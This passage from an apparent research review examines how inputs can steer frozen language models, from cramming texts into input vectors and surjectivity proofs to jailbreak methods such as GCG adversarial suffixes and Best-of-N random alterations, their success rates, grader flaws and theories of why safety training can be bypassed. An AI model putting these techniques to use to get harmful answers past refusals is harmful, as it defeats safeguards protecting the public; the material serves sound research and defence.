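Pythia, Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and later work on newer models mostly addresses a different question. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested whether ordinary requests give reliable control over a property of the whole output. They asked three models with 3 to 4 billion weights for stories at a given formality level between 0 and 1, and told them after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

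Larger models were easier to control but still imprecise. The largest Qwen model tested, with 14 billion weights, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

This study defines reach differently from the one that found a few tokens can force almost any likely word, so their results only appear to be opposites. Cheng and colleagues draw requests from a fixed distribution and discard results that occur too rarely under it, so an output that only one prompt in a million produces counts as unreachable. Their method measures a proposer's ordinary behaviour and does not search for exceptions. They confirmed by hand that some prompt does produce the most formal and the most informal stories.

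*Spurious Prompts* (2026) comes closer to a search, using a generator model to write prompts that are unrelated to the task but shift other models' answers. Prompts made mostly of digits, punctuation and unpronounceable letter clusters worked at least as well as coherent ones for raising accuracy or steering models towards wrong answers. However, these incoherent prompts failed to make the models always choose option A, and the paper concludes that forcing such a specific output requires coherent language.

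In experiments with GCG, gibberish prompts forced specific words and whole sentences, so that conclusion does not hold in general. The generator in *Spurious Prompts* wrote complete prompts, while GCG changes one token at a time and measures the effect on the target after every change. That the generator's gibberish failed is therefore weak evidence that no gibberish prompt would have worked.

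## Optimising the input vector directly

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding, which it looks up in a table. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, the table has 128,256 rows, one per token, each holding 4,096 numbers. The rest of the network works only with these vectors. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can bypass the table and supply any vector of 4,096 numbers, including one that matches no token.

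Optimising the input vector directly avoids the counting limit on short prompts. If each prompt produces one output, a single prompt token can force at most 128,256 different outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Each token of text carries at most 17 bits, so one vector has enough bits to specify any text of up to about 3,860 tokens. Experiments are needed to show whether a frozen model can use that capacity.

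### Cramming a text into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran that experiment. They adapted prompt tuning, the method of *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), which trains a few input vectors to make a frozen model better at a task. Their version trains a vector to make the model write one particular text:

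1. They put a random vector in front of the text.
2. The frozen model predicts each token from the vector and the tokens before it.
3. Gradients of the prediction error show how to adjust the vector, which is the only thing that changes.
4. After up to 5,000 adjustments, they remove the text and let the model generate from the vector alone.

The longest texts took 10 to 20 minutes each on one graphics processor. The table gives the greatest length, in tokens, at which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly from a single vector.

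| Model | Books | Recent fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The models may have seen the books in training, but the fan fiction appeared online too late to be included. The two columns are nearly the same, so the vector was not simply prompting the model to reproduce memorised text.

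The random words are the most important test of the argument from frozen weights. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so the model could have produced much of it unaided. Kuratov and colleagues drew the random texts from a list of 100,000 words, which makes them almost entirely unpredictable. Even if the average word took four tokens, 792 tokens would contain 198 words, and the list allows 10⁹⁹⁰ sequences of that length. Under ordinary input, the model's probability of writing the drawn sequence is at most 10⁻⁹⁹⁰, averaged over all possible sequences.

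Their measurements imply an even larger shift. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vector reduced the total surprisal of random texts by an average of 4,541 bits, a density ratio of about 10¹³⁶⁷. A model that reliably writes such a text is about 3,100 nats from its reference distribution. Best-of-N would need at least 10¹³⁶⁷ samples to make the same change.

What the model learned in training still affects the result. The reduction in surprisal was almost the same for books (4,866 bits) and fan fiction (4,769 bits) as for random words. Each Llama model seems to have a fixed capacity per vector, and a text fits into one vector if its total surprisal is within that capacity. More text fits if it is predictable, because each token uses less capacity. The reference distribution therefore determines how much capacity an output needs, but even a very unlikely output can be within reach. Capacity also depends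 on the weights, since Llama-3.2-1B had more than twice the capacity of Pythia-1.4B with a vector of the same size. It grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens.

The headline lengths are somewhat generous because Kuratov and colleagues scored each prediction with the correct preceding tokens in place, and their 99% threshold allows seven mistakes in 792 tokens. When the model generates freely, an early mistake can cause errors in all the text that follows. For random words, the vector added 623 correct predictions on average, so 792 is probably close to the best case.

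The vector also takes up more storage than the text it reproduces. The searcher supplied all the information about which random words to write, just as someone does when they paste in a text and ask for a copy. The experiment therefore shows how far an input can change a frozen model's output, but it gives no evidence that a search can make the model reveal something the searcher did not know. It also does not test over-optimisation, because the score was the probability of a known text and had no flaw to exploit.

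### Exact copies and one-step generation

Sastre and Rosá (2025) used nearly the same method in *Memory Tokens*, but trained each vector until the model generated the text exactly or 3,000 steps had passed. They call the vectors reversible sentence embeddings because the same model can turn them back into the text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all 60 English and Spanish passages, and those of about 213 tokens took roughly two minutes each.

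Smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced only one of the 20 English passages of that length, although Kuratov and colleagues got the same model to reproduce 512 tokens. The two experiments used different texts and standards of success, but they also differed in the size and number of adjustments to the vector, and the average accuracy of 60% was well short of success. For many of the failed passages, a vector that works probably exists and the search didn't find it.

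Sastre and Rosá also found that the model could recite a passage from its vector but could not use the passage in other ways, such as answering questions about it. They think that this would require further training of the weights.

In these experiments the model still generates one token at a time, with its earlier output as context. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, instead had the model predict every token in a single pass. They trained two vectors, e and m, and gave the model the sequence e, m, m, …, m, with as many vectors as the target had tokens. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of natural text and 512 tokens of random words, again at 99% accuracy.

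A single repeated vector failed even on texts of two tokens, because Llama models use a token's position only to calculate how much attention it receives. If every input vector is the same, every weighted average of them is the same too, so the model has to predict the same token at every position. Adding one different vector at the start allows the predictions to differ, because that vector's share of the attention varies with position.

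One-step generation was sensitive to the random starting values, and larger Pythia models did no better than smaller ones. Mezentsev and Oseledets see no immediate practical use for the method. In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) found that accuracy fell as they added noise to e. They also tried to pull e towards a standard embedding of the sentence's meaning, but a weak pull left the two almost unrelated and a strong one ruined the reconstruction. This is some evidence that the vectors that reconstruct text are not ordinary summaries of its meaning, although the embedding came from a different model, whose coordinates need not correspond to Llama's.

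The solutions are arranged differently in the two methods. When Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same text, the results lay far apart, and vectors on the straight line between two of them produced errors. With one-step generation, vectors on straight lines also produced errors, but slightly curved paths connected the solutions without losing accuracy. Such connected regions might allow a trained network to produce the vectors without a new search for each text.

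### Whether every output has an input

These experiments tested particular texts, but Jiang and Haghtalab wanted a general guarantee. They asked whether a network is surjective, meaning that every output has some input that produces it. A network whose weights are all zero is not surjective, because it gives the same output for every input. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call an architecture almost always surjective if, for all settings of the weights outside a set of measure zero, every output outside another such set has an input that produces it. A set of measure zero has no volume, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area, and training that involves any randomness should practically never produce weights in such a set.

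Their positive result applies to the GPT-style arrangement, which rescales the vector before each block (pre-layer normalisation) and adds the original vector back afterwards (a residual connection). The result holds whether the block f is attention or a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's vector separately, because the rescaling keeps f's output within a fixed range.

The case of single numbers shows why this is enough. Suppose f(x) always lies between −3 and 3, and the target output is 10. The output, x + f(x), is at most 10 at x = 7 and at least 10 at x = 13. It changes continuously with x, so it must equal 10 for some x from 7 to 13. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to vectors. The argument works for every setting of the weights, so these blocks are always surjective, not just almost always. A stack of surjective blocks is also surjective.

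Without this arrangement the guarantee can fail. With some weights, as a token's vector gets longer, the softmax attention it receives falls faster than its length grows. Lengthening the vector then stops having much effect, so some outputs are unreachable. A plain perceptron whose hidden units are never negative also has unreachable outputs if every weight leading to one of its outputs is positive, because that output can never fall below a certain value.

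These counterexamples occupy a nonzero volume of the possible weights, which is enough to disprove "almost always", but that volume can be tiny. With 1,000 hidden units and weights of random sign, the chance that all the weights leading to a given output number are positive is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The negative results therefore don't show that a trained network without normalisation would have unreachable outputs, let alone that the harmful ones would be among them.

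Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that the theorem covers not only language models but also deterministic image generators of the usual design, which can produce any picture if given the right starting noise. That noise may lie far outside the thin shell where ordinary noise falls.

For language models, the theorem's main limitation is that it covers a single pass rather than ordinary generation. It assumes that the searcher can choose the input vector at every position, and it concerns the outputs at those same positions. In a test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Jiang and Haghtalab found inputs that produced all 45 target sentences, including strings of up to 50 random words. They used gradient descent to solve for the input vectors one at a time, which took about ten seconds per token. In normal use, however, the model's output becomes its next input, so the searcher controls only the input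 that comes before generation starts.

They prove that surjectivity fails in a simplified version of that setting. If the network receives its own first output vector as the next input, its second output vector must lie within a fixed distance of the first, so some pairs of output vectors are impossible. They call this limitation "arguably reassuring", but it gives little reassurance about text, since many different output vectors produce the same word. In the cramming experiments, models wrote hundreds of chosen tokens while reading their own output.

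Even if a suitable input exists, it may be hard to find and may not match any tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab add that a searcher generally has to know the target text already. But forcing a model to start with a known phrase can lead it to continue with material the searcher did not have, which is how many jailbreaks work.

### Reciting a text and learning a task

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that input vectors can do less than fine-tuning. They analyse prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors in front of the text at every attention layer as well as at the input. Any text prompt can be written as a set of input vectors, and any set of input vectors as a prefix, so a limit on prefixes also applies to input vectors and text prompts.

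Consider one attention head, which computes weighted averages, and a prefix of a single vector. Let t be the head's output at some position without the prefix, v the vector that the prefix contributes, and a the share of attention that the prefix receives. The new output is

(1 − a) × t + a × v.

Suppose a word gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three other words. A prefix that takes half the attention reduces these shares to 30%, 15% and 5%, which keeps their proportions the same. It also pulls the output towards a vector v that doesn't depend on the text. Fine-tuning can change the proportions.

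Petrov and colleagues show the consequence in a small model with one attention head, trained to sort numbers in ascending order. To sort in descending order, the head has to attend to the largest numbers first. It did so after fine-tuning, but with a trained prefix it kept attending to the zeros and the output was not sorted.

This is compatible with the cramming results because the vector can hold everything needed to specify one fixed text, whereas sorting requires the frozen network to apply a rule to inputs that the searcher has not seen. Petrov and colleagues do construct a model in which one input vector can select any possible completion, or any table of one-token answers to one-token questions, but they designed its weights to read the answers out of the vector. An ordinary trained model does not do this for arbitrary tasks.

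Other theoretical work supports a limit on what a frozen model can learn from its input. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs small datasets that a fixed one-layer transformer cannot memorise, however many input vectors are tuned. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained network as a predictor that has learned a range of tasks and uses the prompt to infer which one applies. On this view, some target tasks have no ideal prompt and can be learned only by changing the weights.

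It is less clear how far the attention argument explains the behaviour of real models. A workshop version of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* described prefixes as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, which the later paper softened to "potentially less expressive". The formula assumes that the prefix leaves the head's other inputs unchanged. This is true in the first layer, but by later layers the prefix has already altered the text's vectors, so the attention between words can change too.

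Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that it does change considerably in large models, but that prefix-tuning still performed badly. They trained models on one example per category and tested them on three classification tasks. The table compares the accuracy of a 32-vector prefix with that of full fine-tuning.

| Task | Llama 2 7B, prefix | Llama 2 7B, full | Qwen2.5 3B, prefix | Qwen2.5 3B, full |
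|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 5.6% | 32.7% | 21.2% | 37.8% |
| DBpedia | 61.3% | 92.6% | 82.0% | 94.4% |
| BigBench | 21.3% | 38.8% | 52.0% | 67.4% |

They blame the competition for attention between the prefix and the text, the a in the formula. Lengthening either one weakens the other's influence. Their remedy adds the prefix's contribution outside the attention calculation, and this matched or beat full fine-tuning in five of the six comparisons. But it also replaces the prefix with a freely trainable matrix, so the gain could come from the matrix's extra flexibility. That matrix is in effect a new set of weights, so the result is weak evidence about what inputs alone can do.

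A prefix can also have effects that no change to an attention head's own weights can reproduce. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates this with a text of one token. Without a prefix, the head can attend only to that token, so its output is a linear function of the token's vector plus a constant, whatever the head's weights. With a prefix, the share of attention each receives depends on the token, so the output generally no longer has this form.

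### From vectors back to text

Any limit proved for input vectors also applies to text prompts, because every text prompt is a sequence of vectors. However, an ability shown with vectors may not be achievable with text. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) likewise ranks ordinary text prompts below trained input vectors, which in its tests worked much less well than a full trained prefix.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove several limits specific to text. If an answer is long enough, a much shorter prompt barely changes its average surprisal per token, because the prompt's influence fades as the answer goes on. If the prompt is instead far longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. They also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no efficient method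 can solve every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

We can infer little from these results about any particular request. The theorems prove that the critical lengths exist but don't calculate them for real models, and searches have found short token strings that force most of the likely next words, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. By the counting argument, which Yu and colleagues also use, a user who can only enter text will usually need a prompt of about 792 tokens to get 792 tokens of random words. But that user can paste in the words and ask the model to repeat them. When the searcher already has the text, using vectors shortens the input but does little to expand the range of outputs the searcher can get.

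Frozen weights still do not imply that search can only find outputs the model already made probable. If a text-only user cannot force some output, the obstacle may be the limited choice of vectors in the token table or the difficulty of the search. A provider can change which vectors are available without changing the weights.

Some systems already let users supply more than text. Models that accept images convert them into vectors, and Jiang and Haghtalab cite attacks that alter an image to make such a model produce unwanted text. Petrov and colleagues mention proposals that companies offering models over the internet should let customers upload prefixes, which would give customers control of the input vectors while the weights stayed on the company's computers. Customers might still lack the gradients that all the cramming experiments used, in which case they would have to search using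 scores alone.

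## Adversarial suffixes and repeated attempts at refused requests

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. One kind is the adversarial suffix, a short and usually unreadable string of tokens that a search program picks and an attacker adds to the end of the request. Jailbreaks are the standard counterexample to the argument that freezing a model's weights limits how far search can change its behaviour. The suffix doesn't change the weights, yet it makes behaviour common that safety training had made rare.

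One objection to the experiments with forced sentences and crammed vectors is that the searcher already had the text. This objection doesn't apply to adversarial suffixes. As Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif explain in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), a suffix search usually rewards only an opening phrase in which the model agrees to help, and the model writes the rest.

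### The suffixes of 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, the gradient-based search that later experiments used to force models to produce single words and sentences. When the output had to match a target exactly, GCG succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for an earlier optimiser, AutoPrompt, and 0% for two others. The paper compared the problem to adversarial images, which still fooled image-recognition systems after years of research. Developers almost never used the best defences against those images, because they were slow, reduced accuracy on ordinary images and stopped only narrowly defined attacks.

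The usual measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attempt gets an answer that a grader judges harmful. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a crude grader used that year, which counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal". This rule could count nonsense as a harmful answer, and a complete answer as a refusal if it contained the word "illegal".

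### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attack can work without gradients or any access to the weights. The attack program makes random surface changes to a request, such as odd capitalisation, while keeping it intelligible. It samples one answer, has a grader judge it, and repeats with new random changes until the grader marks an answer as harmful or the attempts run out. The program does not use failed attempts to choose later changes. Unlike ordinary best-of-N sampling, the method gives the model a different input each time.

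"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 harmful requests on leading models of the time, randomly changing the text of each request for up to 10,000 attempts. The attack succeeded for 89% of requests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 50% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single attempt with the original text succeeded for 0.6% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 attempts were enough for 41% of requests. Similar random changes to images and audio recordings also worked. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the rates don't describe current systems.

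The grader's errors matter more as the number of attempts grows, just as a reward model's errors do in best-of-N sampling. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a false success. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged answer by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

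They found that the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

with a and b fitted to each model. The published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and 10,000 attempts correspond to a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so ten times as many attempts roughly halve the left-hand side. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of the text attack at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

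### Why the power law bends

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the curve is a power law. Once attacks have succeeded on most requests, the negative log of the attack success rate, −ln(ASR), is close to the share of requests on which every attempt has failed. Hughes and colleagues' formula therefore implies that this share falls as a fixed power of N, the number of attempts. For any single request, however, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the average chance of success per attempt, so it falls exponentially with N. The average across requests falls more slowly because it mixes easy requests with hard ones.

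Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half the requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half. After 10 attempts per request, 67% of the requests remain unbroken. This falls to 45% after 100 attempts, 18% after 1,000, and practically none after 10,000. The unbroken share falls quickly at first as the easy requests are broken, then slowly, then exponentially once only the hard ones remain.

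Biroli's model borrows from the physics of particles escaping from traps. Each request has a fixed barrier α, and each random alteration adds a barrier η, so the probability that one answer is unsafe is

p = e^(−α − η/T),

capped at 1, where T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Barriers differ between requests, and five numbers describe their distribution for a given language model. The result is a curve whose exponent keeps rising. In Biroli's data it went from 0.1 at two attempts, where ten times as many attempts would remove only a fifth of the surviving requests, to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, where ten times as many would remove 99%. Biroli attributes the final exponential drop, which other researchers had taken for a change of law, to the limited number of test requests. Once the easier ones have fallen, the hardest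 request determines the curve.

Biroli fitted the five numbers to data from at most 100 alterations per request and used them to predict the surviving share at up to 10,000 alterations. These predictions were off by a factor of at most 1.2. A fitted power law's predictions were off by factors of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the grader.

These experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and most of them added noise to the input vectors instead of changing letters, so they do not refit the 2024 data. The 2024 results show signs of the same bend, though. Hughes and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's curve fell faster than a power law, and their forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates. A defender who relied on the power law would underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

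Biroli's absolute rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. In a blind check of 500 answers from one model, human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the main grader's flags, compared with 79% of a stricter grader's. The model's predictions were about equally accurate with either grader.

### A perfect score that halves

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders on 50 harmful requests. The first looks for refusal phrases, a method used in 2023. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the written instructions of the StrongREJECT benchmark and assesses whether an answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The table gives success rates on Llama 2 7B.

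| Input | Answers per request | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Qwen3 grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Original wording | 100 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| GCG suffix | 1 | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Translation into rarer languages | 4 | 92% | 50% | 2% |

When each request is asked 100 times with no attack, the phrase check suggests that the safety training fails completely. The Qwen3 grader gives half that failure rate, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some answers lacked the listed phrases because they were incoherent. Answers to translated requests often lacked them because the model did the wrong task. Of 50 answers from another model, Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

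Even so, 42% or 50% is well above zero. If every request had the same chance of success, a success rate of only 0.7% per answer would be enough for half of them to succeed within 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. They did not repeat the runs or validate the Qwen3 grader on these answers, and the three models they tested are small.

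In the same rows, 100 answers to the original wording did more damage, by the Qwen3 grader's count, than one answer with a searched suffix. Such comparisons can easily mislead, because measuring the suffix's effect requires the same number of answers for both inputs.

### More draws, or a different distribution

Repeated attempts with altered inputs combine the effect of more draws with the effect of inputs that change the odds on each draw. Biroli's general formula for one request separates the two. With N random alterations and M answers to each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

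1 − (average of (1 − p)^M over alterations)^N.

Suppose one in a hundred alterations to a refused request raises the chance of a harmful answer to 30%, and the rest leave it at zero. Sampling 100 answers from one randomly chosen alteration succeeds about 1% of the time, because that alteration is unlikely to be one that works. Sampling one answer from each of 100 different random alterations succeeds 26% of the time. Both methods sample 100 answers, so the difference comes from the variety of inputs.

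Hughes and colleagues' control experiments show that altering a request works much better than repeating it. With 500 attempts per request, altered text succeeded on 3.5 times as many requests as the original wording for two of three models, and on 22 times as many for the third. They also ran the attack at temperature 0, where a model gives almost the same answer whenever it receives the same input. The attack still worked, with success rates 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. Repeating the original wording at temperature 0 achieved very little, so nearly all of the attack's success at that temperature must have come from the altered inputs.

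The attack also depends partly on luck. When Hughes and colleagues resampled prompts that had worked once, the prompts worked again between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that the attack exploits randomness and doesn't find reliable weaknesses. However, the 46% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the original wording had succeeded for only 0.6% of requests. The two averages cover somewhat different requests, but a gap that large suggests that some random alterations raised the chance of success considerably.

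Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, saved the prompt after every step of five methods for optimising attacks and sampled many answers to each prompt. This let them check whether later prompts were better than the first or whether the attack had only had more chances to succeed. GCG's prompts clearly improved, and PAIR's improved somewhat. The other three methods' prompts mostly did not, although on two models one of these methods started from handwritten templates that already worked well, which left little room for improvement.

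When Llama 3.1 8B was sampled 50 times per request with the original wording, it gave at least one harmful answer for 46% of requests. With 1,000 samples, this rose to 65%. With a GCG suffix, the figure was 37% with one sample and 79% with 50. The suffix therefore produced harmful answers to more requests with 50 samples than the original wording did with 1,000. However, repeated sampling alone accounts for a large part of the increase, so a comparison that ignores the number of samples would overstate the suffix's effect.

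Beyer and colleagues then looked at how the answers had changed. The answers fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant but useless answers, and harmful ones. As the GCG search progressed, refusals became rarer, but the other answers did not become more harmful. This might be expected from a search that rewarded only an agreeable opening, but they found the same pattern with a version that took a harmfulness judge's scores into account, and they could not explain why.

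### Rare behaviour as part of a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why an input can make rare behaviour common. They call their framework behaviour expectation bounds. It gives every sentence a score from −1, very bad, to +1, very good, for some behaviour such as politeness. It then treats the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two components,

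P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the bad component's share before any prompt. Safety training makes α small.

A prompt s acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after the prompt are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

If the bad component is much more likely than the good one to write s, the odds favouring the bad component over the good one rise. Let β be a lower bound on the average logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods for each new sentence, when the bad component writes the sentences. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about e^β or more. If the bad component's initial weight α is one in a billion and β is 5, five sentences multiply the odds by e²⁵, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁰, which makes the bad component about 72 times as likely as the good one.

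If the bad component's average score never exceeds some negative number γ, the theorem says that a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences can bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With the same numbers and ε = 0.1, that is 4.9 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences, because α enters through its logarithm. Returning the best-behaved of n answers adds ln(n)/β, which is less than one sentence for n = 64. A fixed instruction to behave well helps more, since the required prompt grows in proportion to the length of that instruction.

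The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others in many ways, so assuming that a mixture exists adds little. The theorem also requires a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good component by at least β per sentence, however long the text becomes. A component with both properties is almost by definition a persistent bad character that a prompt can call up. According to the paper's abstract, prompts can, within this framework, trigger any behaviour the model has a finite probability of showing. But every finite text has a positive probability, as Wahi's observation about language models implies, and that does not guarantee a component of this kind. The theorem would not apply to a model that tended to recover and refuse after any run of harmful text.

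The proof also treats the prompt as text that the model might have written. Chat models receive markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and training could teach a model to treat a user's bad behaviour as weak evidence about how it should answer. That would mean a small β in the mixture. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, although Wolf and colleagues say the same reasoning extends to longer units of text.

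They could not extract the components of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used it in place of the badly behaved component. When prompted with text from this copy, the original chat model became disagreeable after a few sentences, in line with their estimate of about three. The estimated β, which reflects how easily a prompt can single out the bad behaviour, was five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before safety training. They therefore conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are matters of tone and opinion, so the result may not carry over to detailed dangerous instructions.

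*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to attacks that fill the context with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. It assumes that the model has a hidden harmful mode and a hidden safe mode. Safety training sets the initial log-odds of the harmful mode to a low value, and each example adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the harmful mode than under the safe one. If the harmful mode starts at a probability of 0.1% and each example adds 1 to the log-odds, five examples raise the probability to 13% and ten raise it to 96%. Safe examples lower the log-odds.

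To check the assumption, Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, as it answered in different contexts. After a penalty for complexity, a statistical model with two clusters fitted the recordings better than models with one, three or four clusters. This is consistent with the theory, but the two clusters may partly reflect the kinds of context the experimenters supplied. Finding clusters in internal activity also doesn't establish that the output probabilities combine as the formula requires.

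As a defence, the theory suggests adding safe examples as counter-evidence. But eight safe examples lowered the same model's average score on ordinary benchmarks from 72.1 to 70.4, so Zhang and colleagues add them only when a detector rates the risk as uncertain.

Neither theory predicts that gibberish suffixes should work. They are still compatible with the mixture, because the odds depend only on the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s), which can be large even for a string that is extremely unlikely under both components. A suffix therefore doesn't have to resemble anything a badly behaved character would write. However, this doesn't explain how the model processes suffixes.

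### Whether jailbreaks leave the learned distribution

A defender of the argument from frozen weights can reply that jailbreaks stay within the learned distribution. On this view, the model learned harmful text from its training data, safety training only made that text less likely, and a suffix makes it more likely again.

The evidence about outputs largely supports this. GCG removes refusals but leaves the underlying answers about as harmful as before. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often individual queries led to a harmful output and found that many had a small chance of doing so, often below 1%. Even queries that the model nearly always refused sometimes produced useful instructions when asked repeatedly.

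A jailbreak can also do harm with only a small change in the model's output distribution, measured in nats. Suppose a request has a 1.2% chance of a harmful answer under its original wording, so that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 46% of the time, and a suffix raises that chance to 37%. This shift requires a KL divergence of only about 1 nat. Ordinary best-of-N at N = 6 has about the same limit on KL divergence, yet it could raise the 1.2% chance to at most about 7%. The actual divergence between the texts may be much larger than 1 nat.

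Cherepanova and Zou found that prompts produced by search were about as improbable as random tokens, so a suffix hardly counts as ordinary input. One could still argue that the model handles such strings with abilities it learned normally, and Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used a search similar to GCG to turn readable passages into noisy strings from which two small models could recover the original. They then asked other models questions about the passages.

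On passages about invented entities, five models not used in the search averaged 80% correct with the noisy strings, 98% with the originals and 54% with shuffled words and added symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the averages were 54% with the noisy strings, 88% with the originals and 27% with shuffled words and added symbols. Models without chat training could also do part of the task, so the ability does not come only from learning to follow instructions. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words.

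This shows that text can carry meaning for a model even if it looks like gibberish to a person, but it doesn't show that adversarial suffixes do. Duan and colleagues started their search from the words of a known passage and selected strings that preserved it, whereas a suffix search only has to make the model begin its reply by agreeing.

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how adversarial suffixes work inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They optimised each of 1,200 suffixes against a single harmful request, then tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20–60%.

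They traced the effect to the last few token positions before the answer begins, where the model gathers information from everything it has read. Successful suffixes dominated the information that attention brought to those positions, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. The suffixes' influence was about 1.5 times that of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more strongly, which makes sense because a suffix that outweighs the request should depend less on what the request was.

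Ben-Tov and colleagues confirmed this route through interventions. When they blocked attention from those positions to the suffix, nearly every attack failed, even if they forced the answer to begin with a word of agreement. When they copied the attention outputs at those positions from a successful attack into a failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Weakening the effect at least halved the attacks' success rate and only slightly reduced the model's usefulness. So although the resulting answers may resemble text the model could always write, the input puts the model into a state that ordinary prompts rarely produce.

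The defender's reply therefore works only if "the learned distribution" means the reachable set, but the argument from frozen weights needs it to mean the reference distribution. By saying that safety training only lowered the odds, the defender concedes that an input can raise them again without any change to the weights.

The premise about reward errors offers no protection against jailbreaks, because the searcher wants the harmful answer and even a perfect grader would guide the search towards it. The weights still limit what a suffix can extract, since removing a refusal doesn't give the model knowledge it never had. That limit is less reassuring for models that know more, because their frozen weights hold dangerous knowledge as well as the training that normally keeps it out of their answers.

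## Evolving a system prompt against a flawed reward

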